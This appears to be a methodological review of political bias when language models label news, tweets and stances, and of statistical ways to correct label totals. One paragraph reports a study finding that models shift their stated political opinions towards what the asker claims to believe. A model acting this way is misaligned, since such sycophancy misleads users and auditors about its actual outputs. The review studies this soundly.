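If the prompt contains "N/A" in place of the article, any difference in how likely the model is to answer "left" or "right" must come from the prompt or the labels. Researchers can then use this measurement to correct the model's answers. But "N/A" is not always neutral. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) found that it pushed GPT-J, an older open model, towards the positive class in a hate-speech task, while random English words did not. The paper recommends random words from the kind of text being classified, because a subject's vocabulary alone can favour a label. In political labelling, a test with shuffled words from immigration articles would show whether the subject alone makes a model answer "right".

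Tasks with two texts need particular care. *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports that when both a question and its answer were "N/A", models tended to conclude that the two matched. A model might likewise answer "for" when a stance prompt has "N/A" as both the tweet and the target.

A further difficulty with political labels is that an empty article has no slant, so "neutral" is arguably the correct answer. The method assumes instead that an unbiased model would give every label the same probability when there is nothing to read. The test can therefore measure bias between left and right, but a high probability for "neutral" is not evidence of centre collapse.

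**Changing the order of the options** can show whether position affects a model's labels. Suppose a model labels a balanced set of articles, one third of which are left, three times. It calls 44% of them left when "left" is the first option, 31% when it is second and 27% when it is last. A researcher who used only the first order would report an 11-point surplus of left labels, but the average over the three positions is 34%, less than a point above the true share. The same check would show whether option order contributed to the surpluses in BanglaBias and in Mistral-7B's labels.

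**Renaming the labels** can show whether a model prefers a label's name or its meaning. If A stands for left and B for right, and the two are then swapped, a model that prefers left should switch from A to B, whereas one that prefers the letter A should keep choosing it. Elbouanani and colleagues tried a version of this by replacing "negative", "neutral" and "positive" with −1, 0 and +1. The overall pattern by political alignment stayed similar, so their result does not depend on the words, which is a good reason to take it more seriously than a surplus from a single prompt.

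### Political roles in the prompt

A prompt can also give the model a political identity. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) told eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families to act as a left- or right-wing libertarian, a left- or right-wing authoritarian, or a centrist, and compared the results with those from prompts without a role. For each model and role, they drew 300 combinations of instructions, role descriptions and other prompt features, so that the outcome would not depend on a single wording.

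The models then judged whether 13,320 texts, half of them hateful, were hate speech against a particular group. The roles had shifted the same models' scores on a political orientation test by several points, but they had only modest effects on these judgements. The average probability of "hate" had a standard deviation of at most about 0.13 across political roles, and likewise across wordings of the role. Across rewordings of the instructions, the standard deviation was 0.06 to 0.10 in every model except the smallest, where it reached 0.22.

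Differences between models were often larger, and many of them were differences in the threshold for flagging a text. Without a role, Qwen3-4B recognised 52% of the hateful texts about LGBTQ+ people and Qwen3-8B recognised 89%. Half of the texts about this group were hateful, and the models' precision scores imply that the smaller model flagged about 39% of all the texts and the larger one about 81%. The smaller model was slightly better at telling hateful texts from harmless ones. Given one of each, it would score the hateful text higher 68% of the time, compared with 65% for the larger model. The larger model therefore found more hate speech because its threshold was lower.

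Debevc and colleagues also asked models whether the wording of 30 debate topics was positive or negative towards a target. The roles reduced accuracy more on this task, by an average of 9 to 12 percentage points for the left, right, libertarian and authoritarian roles and by less than 3 points for the centrist role. The researchers suggest that a model in a strong political role answers with its character's view of the issue instead of the sentiment in the text. The left and right roles differed by only 1.2 points, and one topic accounts for 3.3 points, so the experiment gives no reason to think that either role labels more accurately.

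Persona experiments show that a political role can change a model's labels, but not that a model without a role behaves as though it had one. If a model's labels are almost the same without a role as in the "libertarian left" role, the model may have similar politics, or the role may have little effect on that task.

### From a causal effect to ordinary use

If only one element changes and the label changes too, that element caused the change, at least for that model, prompt and set of texts. The effect on a real collection also depends on how often the element appears in it. Adding the Freedom Party's name reduced positive labels by 15.9 points. If 5% of the statements in a collection named the party and the effect were the same, the share of positive labels would fall by only 0.8 points. A researcher who labelled only the party's own manifestos, with its name in every statement, would see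 the full effect.

Real texts also tend to pair names with fitting content, so a swap can produce rare combinations, such as a Green Party statement that demands faster deportations. A model's response to these may be a poor guide to its usual behaviour. A name swap holds constant everything else that distinguishes left-wing from right-wing writing, so it would miss a model that ignores names but misjudges one side's arguments or vocabulary.

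The most direct way to measure the effect in ordinary use is to run the experiment on a random sample of the articles the researcher plans to label. The model labels each article twice, once as published and once with the names of politicians, parties and outlets removed. The difference in the share of articles given each label shows how much the names contribute to that collection's totals, and McNemar's test can show whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

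## Whether label tendencies match the model's stated opinions and writing

If a label tendency comes from a model's political opinions, models with stronger opinions should mislabel more, and in a predictable direction. To test this, a study must measure both how a model labels text and either the opinions the same model states or how it writes, which few studies do.

### Questionnaires and labels from the same 26 models

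The largest such test is *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, January 2026), an audit that gave 26 models three political orientation tests, ten times each. The models, which included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, also rated about 1,060 news articles from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right), based on the headline and opening paragraph. Each article's reference label was its outlet's rating on Ground News, a website that averages the ratings of AllSides, Ad Fontes Media and Media Bias/Fact Check.

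The best-known of the three tests, the Political Compass, has 62 statements and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It converts the answers into an economic score (left to right) and a social score (libertarian to authoritarian), each from −10 to +10. The average scores of 25 of the 26 models fell in the libertarian-left quadrant. The exception, Cohere's Command R, was economically left but slightly authoritarian.

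The economic half of this result holds on the other two tests, where only Grok 4 scored to the right of the midpoint. The libertarian half is doubtful, because 21 of the 26 models scored on the authoritarian side of SapplyValues, a 46-statement test that measures attitudes to authority separately from cultural progressivism. Across the models, the social score on the Political Compass had almost no correlation with the SapplyValues authority score (0.05) but a fairly strong one with progressivism (−0.64). A libertarian score on the Political Compass may therefore mostly reflect cultural progressivism.

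The January version of the paper then compares the models' economic scores with their labelling errors on economic news. The correlation is 0.065, so the scores explain 0.4% of the variation in errors. The March version reports three regressions, each with one data point per model (n = 26):

MAE(far right) − MAE(far left) = β₀ + β₁ × cultural progressivism

MDE(centre) = β₀ + β₁ × economic equality + β₂ × societal progress

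MAE(right) = β₀ + β₁ × Political Compass economic score

MAE is the mean absolute error, measured here in scale steps. MDE, the mean directional error, is the average of the rating minus the reference label, so a negative value means the ratings are too far left. None of the regressions showed a significant relationship, and the lowest p-value was 0.066.

Only the regression for centre articles tests whether opinions predict the direction of errors. The paper's explanation of this regression reverses the sign by describing negative values as a tendency to rate centrist articles as more right-leaning. The regression for the extremes depends on just three far-left articles, so much of its result is noise.

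A null result from 26 models is also weak evidence that no relationship exists. Power is the chance that a test will detect a relationship that exists. With 26 models and one predictor, power reaches 80% only if the true correlation is about 0.53 or more. A correlation of 0.36, a medium effect on the paper's scale, would go undetected more than half the time. These figures are optimistic, because eight of the models come from OpenAI and four from Meta, and related models are not independent data points. The paper describes a power calculation based on the observed effects, but that method only restates the p-value.

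Calculated from the averages the paper prints for each model, the correlation between a model's mean directional error on all articles and its economic score is 0.02. The correlation is −0.04 for the social score and 0.08 for progressivism. The 95% interval for the economic score runs from about −0.37 to +0.41, which rules out a strong relationship but not a moderate one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model furthest left on economics at −6.5, rated articles 0.21 steps too far left on average. Grok 4, the closest to the centre at −0.4, rated them 0.38 steps too far left. This comparison doesn't depend on where Ground News puts the centre, because the models rated nearly all the same articles.

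A more basic limit is that the audit contains no clearly right-wing model. It compares moderately left models with ones further left, and a model with conservative opinions might label news quite differently.

### The direction of the errors

The models' ratings were on average 0.26 steps too far left, and 24 of the 26 models erred in that direction. This figure is an average over all the articles, although the January version describes it as a tendency to label neutral articles as left-leaning. Some of the shift comes from centre collapse, in which models rate articles too close to 0. The collection has more strongly right-wing articles than strongly left-wing ones, so the average reference label is +0.09, and a model that rated everything 0 would have a mean directional error of −0.09. Centre collapse of this kind could therefore account for at most about a third of the shift.

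Nearly all of these models gave left-leaning answers on economics and rated articles as further left than they are. Under Lin and colleagues' rule, a left-leaning model rates articles as further right than they are, so the rule would classify these models as right-leaning.

Zhang and colleagues' rule, under which a model aligned with the right misses left-wing slant, doesn't fit either, because it gives the wrong answer for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In their labelling tests, Gemini missed more left-wing than right-wing articles, yet it scored well to the left on economics (−6.3) in the March version of the audit. GPT-4o-mini also scored well to the left (−4.9) but was better at recognising left-wing articles, so Lin and colleagues' rule gives the wrong answer for that model.

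### Far-left and far-right articles

The audited models recognised 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.1% of far-right content. Sakhawat and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made them too cautious to recognise far-right material.

The far-left figure comes from three articles and the far-right figure from 28, each rated by up to 26 models. Both percentages work out at 15 correct ratings, out of 78 for the far left and 728 for the far right. A single easily recognised article could have produced all 15 correct far-left ratings. Three articles are far too few to support a figure as precise as a ninefold difference in accuracy.

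The larger categories provide better evidence, and they show a milder imbalance. The models rated left articles (about 55) correctly 42% of the time and right articles (about 130) correctly 26% of the time. But the general shift to the left is nearly enough to produce this gap. If a model's errors mostly point towards the centre, moving every rating 0.26 steps left adds 0.26 to its average error on right-wing articles and subtracts 0.26 from its average error on left-wing ones, for an expected difference of 0.52 steps. The actual difference is 0.60 for left and right articles and 0.58 for the extremes, so a specific failure to recognise far-right articles would explain little of it.

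### Why questionnaire scores are unstable

Questionnaire scores might fail to predict labels because the scores themselves are poor measures of opinion. The audit found them very stable. In a check added in the March version, seven models answered each test under ten rewordings of the instructions. For eight of the nine scores, 96% to 99% of the variation came from differences between models, and the rewording never accounted for more than 2%. (One of the seven, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored +3.0 on economics, so not every recent model is on the left.)

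In September 2026, Debevc and colleagues found much less stability, mainly because they varied more than the opening instruction. They gave the Political Compass test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages, varying the answer format, option order and introduction. Most models still leaned libertarian-left on average, but changing only the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. For comparison, the standard deviation between the 26 audited models on the economic scale is 1.4 points.

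Debevc and colleagues also reconstructed the test's scoring formula by submitting 372 sets of random answers to its website. Only 18 statements affect the economic score, and switching from one extreme answer to the other on one of them changes the score by 1.1 points on average. Two models whose economic scores are a point apart may therefore differ in their answer to only one statement.

Forced choice creates a separate problem. If "strongly disagree" is always the first option, a model that always picks the first option scores 0 on economics and +4.4 on the social scale, which looks clearly authoritarian. Reversing the options and averaging the results removes this error, but it also puts a model at the centre of the compass if it guesses at random or chooses by an option's position or letter. A score near zero may therefore not mean centrist opinions. (A model that agrees with every statement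 can still score away from the centre, because the test scores agreement as a political position.) Gemma 3 1B scored near the centre, and its answers were left-leaning on 50% of the economic statements, the share expected by chance. For Gemma 3 27B the share was 71%.

Letting a model write freely before it chooses an option can also change its score. In Debevc and colleagues' tests, ordinary chat moved the scores about 0.7 points towards the libertarian left, although chance could explain a shift of that size. When the Qwen models reasoned first, the shift was 1.9 points on economics and 1.5 on social questions. These comparisons used only 12 matching prompts per model. Asking models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter" moved every model's social score in the chat tests 0.6 to 3.1 points towards the authoritarian end.

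One of their results resembles the threshold problem in labelling. By default, Gemma 3 27B gave a "strongly" answer to 61% of the economic statements. When the model was prompted to be a centrist, that share fell to 21%, but the share of left-leaning answers fell only from 71% to 64%. Its answers became milder but rarely changed sides, similar to the effect of widening a labeller's centre band.

Models' stated opinions also depend on who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* kept the Political Compass statements and more than 1,500 survey questions fixed and changed only what the prompt said about the asker. All six models leaned left by default, and their answers shifted strongly when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican.

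This instability makes the audit's null result harder to interpret, because noise in a measurement weakens its correlation with other measurements. If only half of the variation in questionnaire scores reflected lasting differences in opinion, a true correlation of 0.5 with labelling errors would appear as 0.35, which a study of 26 models would probably miss.

### Writing left and right on request

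Another approach compares labels with what the models write. Kennedy and colleagues had the nine models from their labelling test summarise 1,000 articles, split equally between left, centre and right. Each model wrote summaries of about 100 tokens under four instructions: be faithful to the article, or write from the centre, the left or the right. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled every summary. For the last three instructions, the reference is the slant that the prompt asked for.

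| Model | Kappa when labelling articles | "Left" summaries judged left | "Right" summaries judged right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.22 | 85% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 0.21 | 89% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.21 | 64% | 53% |
| Grok 4 | 0.14 | 95% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 25% | 7% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.09 | 12% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.06 | 52% | 32% |
| Phi 4 mini | 0.03 | 17% | 10% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.00 | 72% | 17% |

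How a model labels political slant is a poor guide to how well it can write with that slant. Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and Grok largely agreed with each other when they labelled articles, but their success rates at writing right-wing summaries ranged from 53% to 83%. Ministral's labels matched the reference no better than chance, yet it wrote recognisably left-wing summaries far more often than Llama or Qwen did.

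However, Grok's strong right-wing summaries show that it follows the instruction well. They don't show its opinions or what it would write without the instruction.

The faithful summaries come closer to ordinary use. Gemini gave 41% to 44% of the commercial models' faithful summaries the same label as the original article. It had matched only 47% of the reference labels when it read full articles, so the summaries seem to lose little of the slant that Gemini can detect. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that the match rate for faithful summaries is low because the articles are less pointed than summaries written to be partisan.

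Gemini recognised all nine models' left-wing summaries more often than their right-wing ones. The models may write weaker right-wing text, or Gemini may have a higher threshold for answering "right". In the threshold model, if a model's left and right summaries were equally slanted, with average positions of −1.5 and +1.5 and the same noise as before, a judge with cut-points at −0.5 and +1.2 would recognise 84% of the left summaries and 62% of the right ones. Those figures almost exactly match Claude's results. Differences between models are more trustworthy because Gemini labelled all the summaries, so its threshold can't explain why it recognised Grok's right-wing summaries more often than Claude's.

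### Judging a model with a model

Gemini was both a judge and one of the nine writers. Lin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge only its own text. They gave it the first 20 to 320 tokens of each FlipBias article and asked it to continue. GPT-3.5 then labelled about 70% of the continuations centrist, while their other methods labelled about 15% centrist.

One of those methods used embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers that can be compared for similarity. It compared each continuation with a left, a centre and a right article about the same event and gave it the label of the closest one. Another counted words that are much more common in left-wing or right-wing articles. Lin and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 repeat its labelling after showing it the three articles. The table gives the share of continuations classed as left, excluding those classed as centrist.

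| Method | 20 tokens | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no reference articles | 42% | 19% | 20% | 41% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5, three reference articles | 71% | 54% | 53% | 51% | 48% |
| Similarity, OpenAI embeddings | 53% | 53% | 54% | 55% | 41% |
| Similarity, T5 embeddings | 50% | 50% | 53% | 52% | 58% |

The openings came equally from left, centre and right articles, so a result near 50% would suggest that the continuations favour neither side. GPT-3.5 labelled most of its slanted continuations right-wing at every length when it had no reference articles, but labelled most of them left-wing at every length except the longest when it had them. The two sets of embeddings give different directions at 320 tokens. Lin and colleagues conclude that the continuations lean left when the opening is short, but the T5 results at 20 and 40 tokens show no lean. GPT-3.5's writing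 may lean slightly left, but the choice of judge affects the result more than any such lean does.

When a model judges texts for a political bias that it has itself, its labels can hide that bias completely. Suppose a model writes 40 left-wing, 40 centrist and 20 right-wing texts because its training made left-wing positions its default. When it then labels these texts, it also treats left-wing positions as ordinary, so it calls 80% of the left-wing texts centrist but only 60% of the right-wing ones. It labels the centrist texts correctly. The resulting count is 8 left-wing, 84 centrist and 8 right-wing texts, which shows no lean even though the model wrote twice as many left-wing texts as right-wing ones.

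Using a different model as the judge helps only if that model has different tendencies, and the commercial models in Kennedy and colleagues' study mostly gave similar labels. Reference articles give the judge a fixed comparison, but they also influence what counts as the centre. The most direct check is to compare the judge's labels with people's labels on a sample of the texts, which shows how often the judge makes each kind of error.

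### Default positions in ordinary writing requests

In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) included that check in a much larger test of writing. They collected real requests to chatbots and turned them into 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about" followed by a blank. They filled the blank with 212 political issues, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative wording, for a total of about 2.5 million prompts. Their experiments used 1,000 of the templates and five responses per prompt from eight models available in November 2024. The models could write as they normally would instead of choosing from a list of answers.

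Llama-3.1-70B labelled each response on a five-step scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals. Röttger and colleagues chose it from 13 candidate models by comparing each model's labels with human labels for 500 responses. Its F1, averaged over the labels, was 0.77, or 0.88 when they merged "only" with "mostly". Llama-3.1-70B was also one of the eight models that wrote the responses, which creates the same circularity as in Kennedy and colleagues' study. This is less worrying here because the human labels show that Llama almost never labelled support as opposition. Judging whether a text supports a named policy also leaves less room for disagreement about where the centre lies than judging whether it is left-wing.

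The main result measures how often a model takes the same position on an issue when the prompt words it neutrally, without comparing that position to an outside reference. Depending on the model, at least half of the responses had the same label on 74% to 85% of the issues. These percentages include issues on which the usual response was neutral. GPT-4o-mini had a usual position on 180 of the 212 issues, but that position was neutral on 69 of them, so it regularly took a side on 111 issues, or 52%. The lowest share for any model was 43%.

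Taking a side is sometimes acceptable. GPT-4o-mini was most consistent on issues such as domestic violence, the Holocaust and racial discrimination, where few people would want a balanced essay. But Röttger and colleagues consider most of the 212 issues politically contested, and their examples of clear default positions include one on gender-inclusive language.

For 20 of the issues, they also compared the models with American voters. All eight models were much closer to Democrats' opinions than to Republicans'. This result shows which party's voters a model's writing resembles, not how far the writing is from neutral. It agrees with the questionnaires on the general direction, and it comes from the kind of request that people actually make. But the 20 issues are less than a tenth of the total, and a different selection could widen or narrow the distance to either party.

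## Removing or correcting a label tendency

A researcher can get accurate label counts without knowing why a model overuses a label. One option is to change the model's answers with a new prompt, further training or an adjustment to its label probabilities. Another is to keep the answers and correct the totals, using a sample of articles that people have also labelled. Attempts to change the answers have often replaced one label tendency with another, while corrected totals can be accurate even when many individual labels are wrong.

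### Prompts and further training

Lin and colleagues tested several remedies for GPT-3.5 on FlipBias. In the simplest, they added one sentence to the prompt, asking the model to make sure its answer was unbiased and did not rely on stereotypes. The last column is calculated from their precision and recall scores.

| Change to GPT-3.5 | BTI-1 | BTI-2 | Left and right articles called left or right | Centre articles called left or right |
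|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.06 | +0.01 | 15.4% | 4% |
| Definitions of left, right and centre | +0.03 | 0.00 | 9.4% | 2% |
| Six labelled headlines | +0.04 | 0.00 | 9.7% | 2% |
| Request to be unbiased | +0.01 | 0.00 | 6.7% | 1% |
| Training on left articles | 0.00 | −1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Training on left and centre articles | −0.17 | −0.41 | 43.0% | 41% |
| Training on equal numbers of all three | 0.00 | −0.68 | 89.9% | 82% |

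The request to be unbiased removed most of the lean as measured by BTI-1, and Lin and colleagues describe the effects of such prompts as impressive. But the model now labelled 93% of the slanted articles "center" or "uncertain", and a model that always answers "center" scores zero on both indices. Widening the labeller's centre band produced the same false improvement in the threshold model. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the request made the model more cautious and less accurate.

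Further training had the opposite effect. After training on 300 left-wing articles, GPT-3.5 answered "left" every time, which made it useless as a classifier. Its BTI-2 was the most right-leaning possible, but its BTI-1 was zero, which indicates perfect balance, because it never answered "center". The F1 for telling slanted articles from centre ones rose from 26% to 80%, but only because two-thirds of the collection is slanted.

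Balanced training data did not produce balanced labels either. After training on equal numbers of left, centre and right articles, GPT-3.5 labelled about 75% of the centre articles left and 7% right. BERT, a much smaller and older language model, leaned right after training on the same mix, with a BTI-2 of +0.22.

No single index can show that a remedy has worked. A quick way to check an index is to calculate its score for a model that always gives the same label. If that score is perfect, the index is informative only when read alongside the recall for every label.

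The same prompt can also help one model and harm another. Kotte tried four prompts on the abortion tweets, of which 67.5% have the reference label "against". Asking for brief reasoning raised Mistral-7B's share of "against" labels from 43.9% to 53.9%, the closest any model came to the reference share, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 43.9% to 40.7%. Adding language about safety and fairness lowered Mistral's share to 37.1%.

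### Naming the political group

A prompt can also supply information that the model lacked. Yang and colleagues repeated their vote-prediction test with the speaker's political group added to the prompt. Accuracy rose in 26 of the 35 combinations of model and group, fell in eight and stayed the same in one.

The gains varied by political group and model. Averaged over the five models, accuracy rose by 3.9 percentage points for the Conservatives and Reformists and 3.1 for the far right, but only 1.1 for the far left, whose gap behind the far right widened from 10 points to 12. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 10.8 points on the Conservatives and Reformists, while Llama-3.2-3B lost 3.2. Many of the smaller changes could easily be due to chance. For example, GPT-4o's gain of 2.3 points on the far left amounts to three votes out of 133.

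Group identifiers are therefore better understood as extra evidence than as a way to correct bias. They can help researchers predict votes, but they create a problem for researchers who want to know what a speech supports, because the model's answer may reflect the group's reputation, as it did with party names in the Austrian manifestos.

### Calibrating label probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each possible label before it answers. The probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the articles with a 70% probability of "left" really are left. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) describes one kind of miscalibration as a constant b that shifts every probability on the log-odds scale:

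new probability = σ(log-odds of the old probability + b)

Here σ converts log-odds back into a probability. If a model underuses "left", a b of 0.8 raises a 40% probability of "left" to 60%, which changes the article's label if there are only two labels. A researcher can choose b so that the average probability of "left" matches the share of left articles in a human-labelled sample.

This has the same effect as moving a cut-point in the threshold model. It changes how many articles get the label but not their order, so it cannot help a model that cannot tell left articles from the rest. The right b for one collection may also be wrong for another. If an article has a calibrated 60% probability of being left-wing in a collection that is half left-wing, it should get only 27% in one that is one-fifth left-wing.

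Calibrated probabilities also let a researcher estimate the share of articles with each label without labelling each article. If ten articles each have a 30% probability of being left, about three of them are. A model that picks the more likely of two labels would label none of them left, but averaging the probabilities gives an estimate of 30%.

### Working back from the confusion matrix

If only the final labels are available, a researcher can still estimate the true shares from the model's error rates. Let m_ij be the share of articles with reference label i to which the model gives label j. These rates form a matrix M, which is the confusion matrix with each row turned into percentages. The predicted share of label j is the sum of what it receives from every reference label:

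q_j = Σ p_i × m_ij, or q = Mᵀp

The researcher knows q from the new collection and M from a labelled sample, so the true shares follow by inverting the matrix:

p = (Mᵀ)⁻¹q

According to *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016), practitioners have used this method since at least the 1960s. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) showed in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that it works even with a biased and inaccurate classifier, provided that M has an inverse and the mix of articles within each category stays the same.

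In the invented example of 100 articles, the model called 55% of the left articles left, 40% centre and 5% right. Suppose that it now labels 10,000 new articles and calls 30.5% left, 44% centre and 25.5% right. With rounded error rates, the three equations are:

0.55 p_left + 0.10 p_centre + 0.03 p_right = 0.305

0.40 p_left + 0.80 p_centre + 0.27 p_right = 0.440

0.05 p_left + 0.10 p_centre + 0.70 p_right = 0.255

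The solution is 50% left, 20% centre and 30% right. The raw labels made the centre look like the largest category when it was the smallest.

The 50% estimate has a margin of about 18 points either way, because the error rates come from only 100 articles. Labelling 100 random articles from the new collection by hand would give a margin of about 10 points without using the model. The matrix correction is therefore most useful when a large labelled sample already exists. Sampling error can also produce a negative share. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes an alternative to inverting the matrix, in which one searches for the shares that come closest to reproducing the model's labels. The search can exclude negative shares.

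### When the matrix correction fails

The correction becomes unstable when the model labels different categories in nearly the same way. The two-label version shows why. If r is the share of slanted articles that the model calls slanted, and f is the share of centre articles that it calls slanted, then the true share of slanted articles is

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

When r − f is small, a small error in q causes a large error in the estimate of the true share. Vicuna-7B called 19.1% of the slanted articles in FlipBias slanted and about 18% of the centre ones, so an error of one point in q would move the estimate by about 90 points. For GPT-3.5, the same error would move it by about 9 points, or by 18 points when the prompt asked the model to be unbiased. That request improved BTI-1 but made the true shares harder to recover. For the model trained on left articles alone, r − f is zero, so no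 estimate is possible.

A label that the model never uses causes a similar failure. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model checking AI agents' work reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. The corrected figure is zero or less, because there are no positive labels to scale up.

The other main danger is that the error rates differ between the checked sample and the new texts. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that the method works if the category shares change but the texts within each category stay alike. Suppose that the left-wing articles among the 10,000 are milder than those in the checked sample, so the model recognises 45% of them instead of 55% and labels the additional missed articles as centre. The correction would then give 39% left instead of 50%, and the mistake could not be detected from the model's labels. This risk is realistic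 because GPT-3.5's errors on FlipBias varied widely between topics.

Corrections are especially likely to mislead in comparisons, because a labeller's error rates can differ between the things compared. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models mark two other models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, r − f for one judge was 0.09 with one model's answers and 0.38 with the other's. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates produced a confident conclusion in the wrong direction. A researcher who measured a labeller's errors on one newspaper and applied them to another could make the same mistake.

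*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends drawing the checked items from the same collection as the items being measured, using the same sampling method, because error rates from a convenience sample can make the correction inaccurate.

### Adding a random human-labelled sample

If people label a random sample of the new collection itself, the researcher no longer needs to assume that error rates carry over. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, measures the gap between model and human labels in the sample and subtracts it from the model's total:

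corrected share = model's share in the collection − (model's share in the sample − human share in the sample)

This works for any model. If a model answers "left" every time, the formula simply returns the human share in the sample.

Pournaki and Olbrich (2026) used this method in *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*. Qwen3-32B sorted 17.7 million German tweets into antagonisation, criticism or neither. Antagonising tweets treat an opponent as an enemy or belittle them. The researchers labelled 1,000 of the tweets themselves and corrected the results for each political camp separately. The table shows the share of antagonising tweets.

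| Accounts | Human-labelled tweets | Model's share | Corrected share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 34.2% | 32.7% (30.2 to 35.3) |
| Left-leaning | 377 | 28.9% | 28.4% (24.4 to 32.3) |
| Right-leaning | 344 | 46.2% | 48.8% (44.2 to 53.4) |
| Not assigned to a camp | 279 | 26.8% | 18.9% (14.4 to 23.3) |

The difference between the camps grew from 17.3 to 20.4 points after correction, so the model's errors do not explain it, though chance could account for the increase. Separate corrections mattered more for the unassigned accounts, whose corrected share was 18.9%. Subtracting the overall gap of 1.5 points would have given 25.3%.

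The 17.7 million model labels added little precision. Treating them all as correct would give a margin of error of about 0.02 points, but Pournaki and Olbrich report 2.5 points. The 1,000 human labels alone would give about 2.9 points, so the model's labels improved precision about as much as 300 more human labels would have. The true uncertainty may be slightly larger, because the researchers seem to have refined their prompt on the same 1,000 tweets.

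The original method can give less precise estimates than human labels alone when the model is poor. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the model's labels less weight when they are less accurate.

Design-based supervised learning uses the same idea and lets researchers give some texts a higher chance of human labelling than others. Both methods also work for regressions. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replace each text's label with

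g_i + (R_i / π_i) × (Y_i − g_i)

Here g_i is a prediction based on the model's label and other information about the text, and Y_i is the human label. R_i is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π_i is the probability of choosing the text for human labelling. If people label 100 of 10,000 texts at random, π_i is 0.01, so each human correction counts for 100 texts. A researcher can label more of the texts that the model called "right", as long as every text has a known chance of selection above zero. Picking texts because they look interesting breaks this condition.

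Egami and colleagues tested the method on tasks with about 500 texts each, using 100 human labels and Flan-UL2, an open language model. On a misinformation task, the model was 77.6% accurate, but shares calculated directly from its labels were off by 9.0 points, and their 95% intervals contained the true share only 0.6% of the time. The method removed the bias, and its intervals contained the true share 96.2% of the time. Its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On a news task where the model was only 40.3% accurate, the typical errors were 4.5 points with the method and 4.7 with human labels alone, so poor model labels helped little but did not make the estimates worse.

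All of these methods correct the totals towards the human labels, whatever the quality of those labels. Pournaki and Olbrich disagreed on 256 of the 1,000 tweets before they settled on final labels. In the earlier example with two careful annotators, a perfect correction would give 30% neutral articles if it used A's labels and 70% if it used B's.

### Effects on research conclusions

Many studies compare groups instead of estimating one share. If a labeller has the same error rates for both groups, the difference between them shrinks:

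q_A − q_B = (r − f) × (p_A − p_B)

If the error rates are the same for both newspapers, a study may miss a real difference between them, but it won't reverse one as long as r is larger than f. Different error rates can reverse it. Suppose 40% of newspaper A's articles and 30% of newspaper B's are left-wing, and a model recognises 55% of A's and 80% of B's without labelling any other articles left-wing. It will report 22% for A and 24% for B. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that prestige cues alone moved models' ratings by 12 to 13 points, so a well-known newspaper's name could plausibly change a model's error rates.

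In 2025, Baumann and colleagues reran published research tasks using labels from language models. Depending on the model, 4% to 16% of real differences came out as statistically significant in the wrong direction. Even when the direction was right, the estimated size was off by 41% to 77% on average. The risk of a wrong conclusion was as low as 5% for detecting humour but exceeded 65% for some models that sorted tweets by ideology.

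Better prompts do little to prevent errors. Prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the variation in errors that Baumann and colleagues could explain. But someone free to choose among their models and prompts could find a statistically significant effect for 94% of the hypotheses where no effect existed, and reverse the direction of 68% of the real effects. Researchers can guard against this by fixing the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination they try.

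Human labels helped more, but only with the right analysis. When Baumann and colleagues added human labels to uncorrected model labels, they still got false positives for 30% to 38% of the hypotheses without a true effect, far above the intended 5%. Design-based supervised learning and a related method greatly reduced this rate, but they missed real effects up to 60 percentage points more often. Part of that increase arises because these methods account for uncertainty from labelling errors, while the uncorrected analysis treats thousands of fallible labels as correct. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels worked best on average but still led to wrong conclusions for about 20% of the hypotheses.
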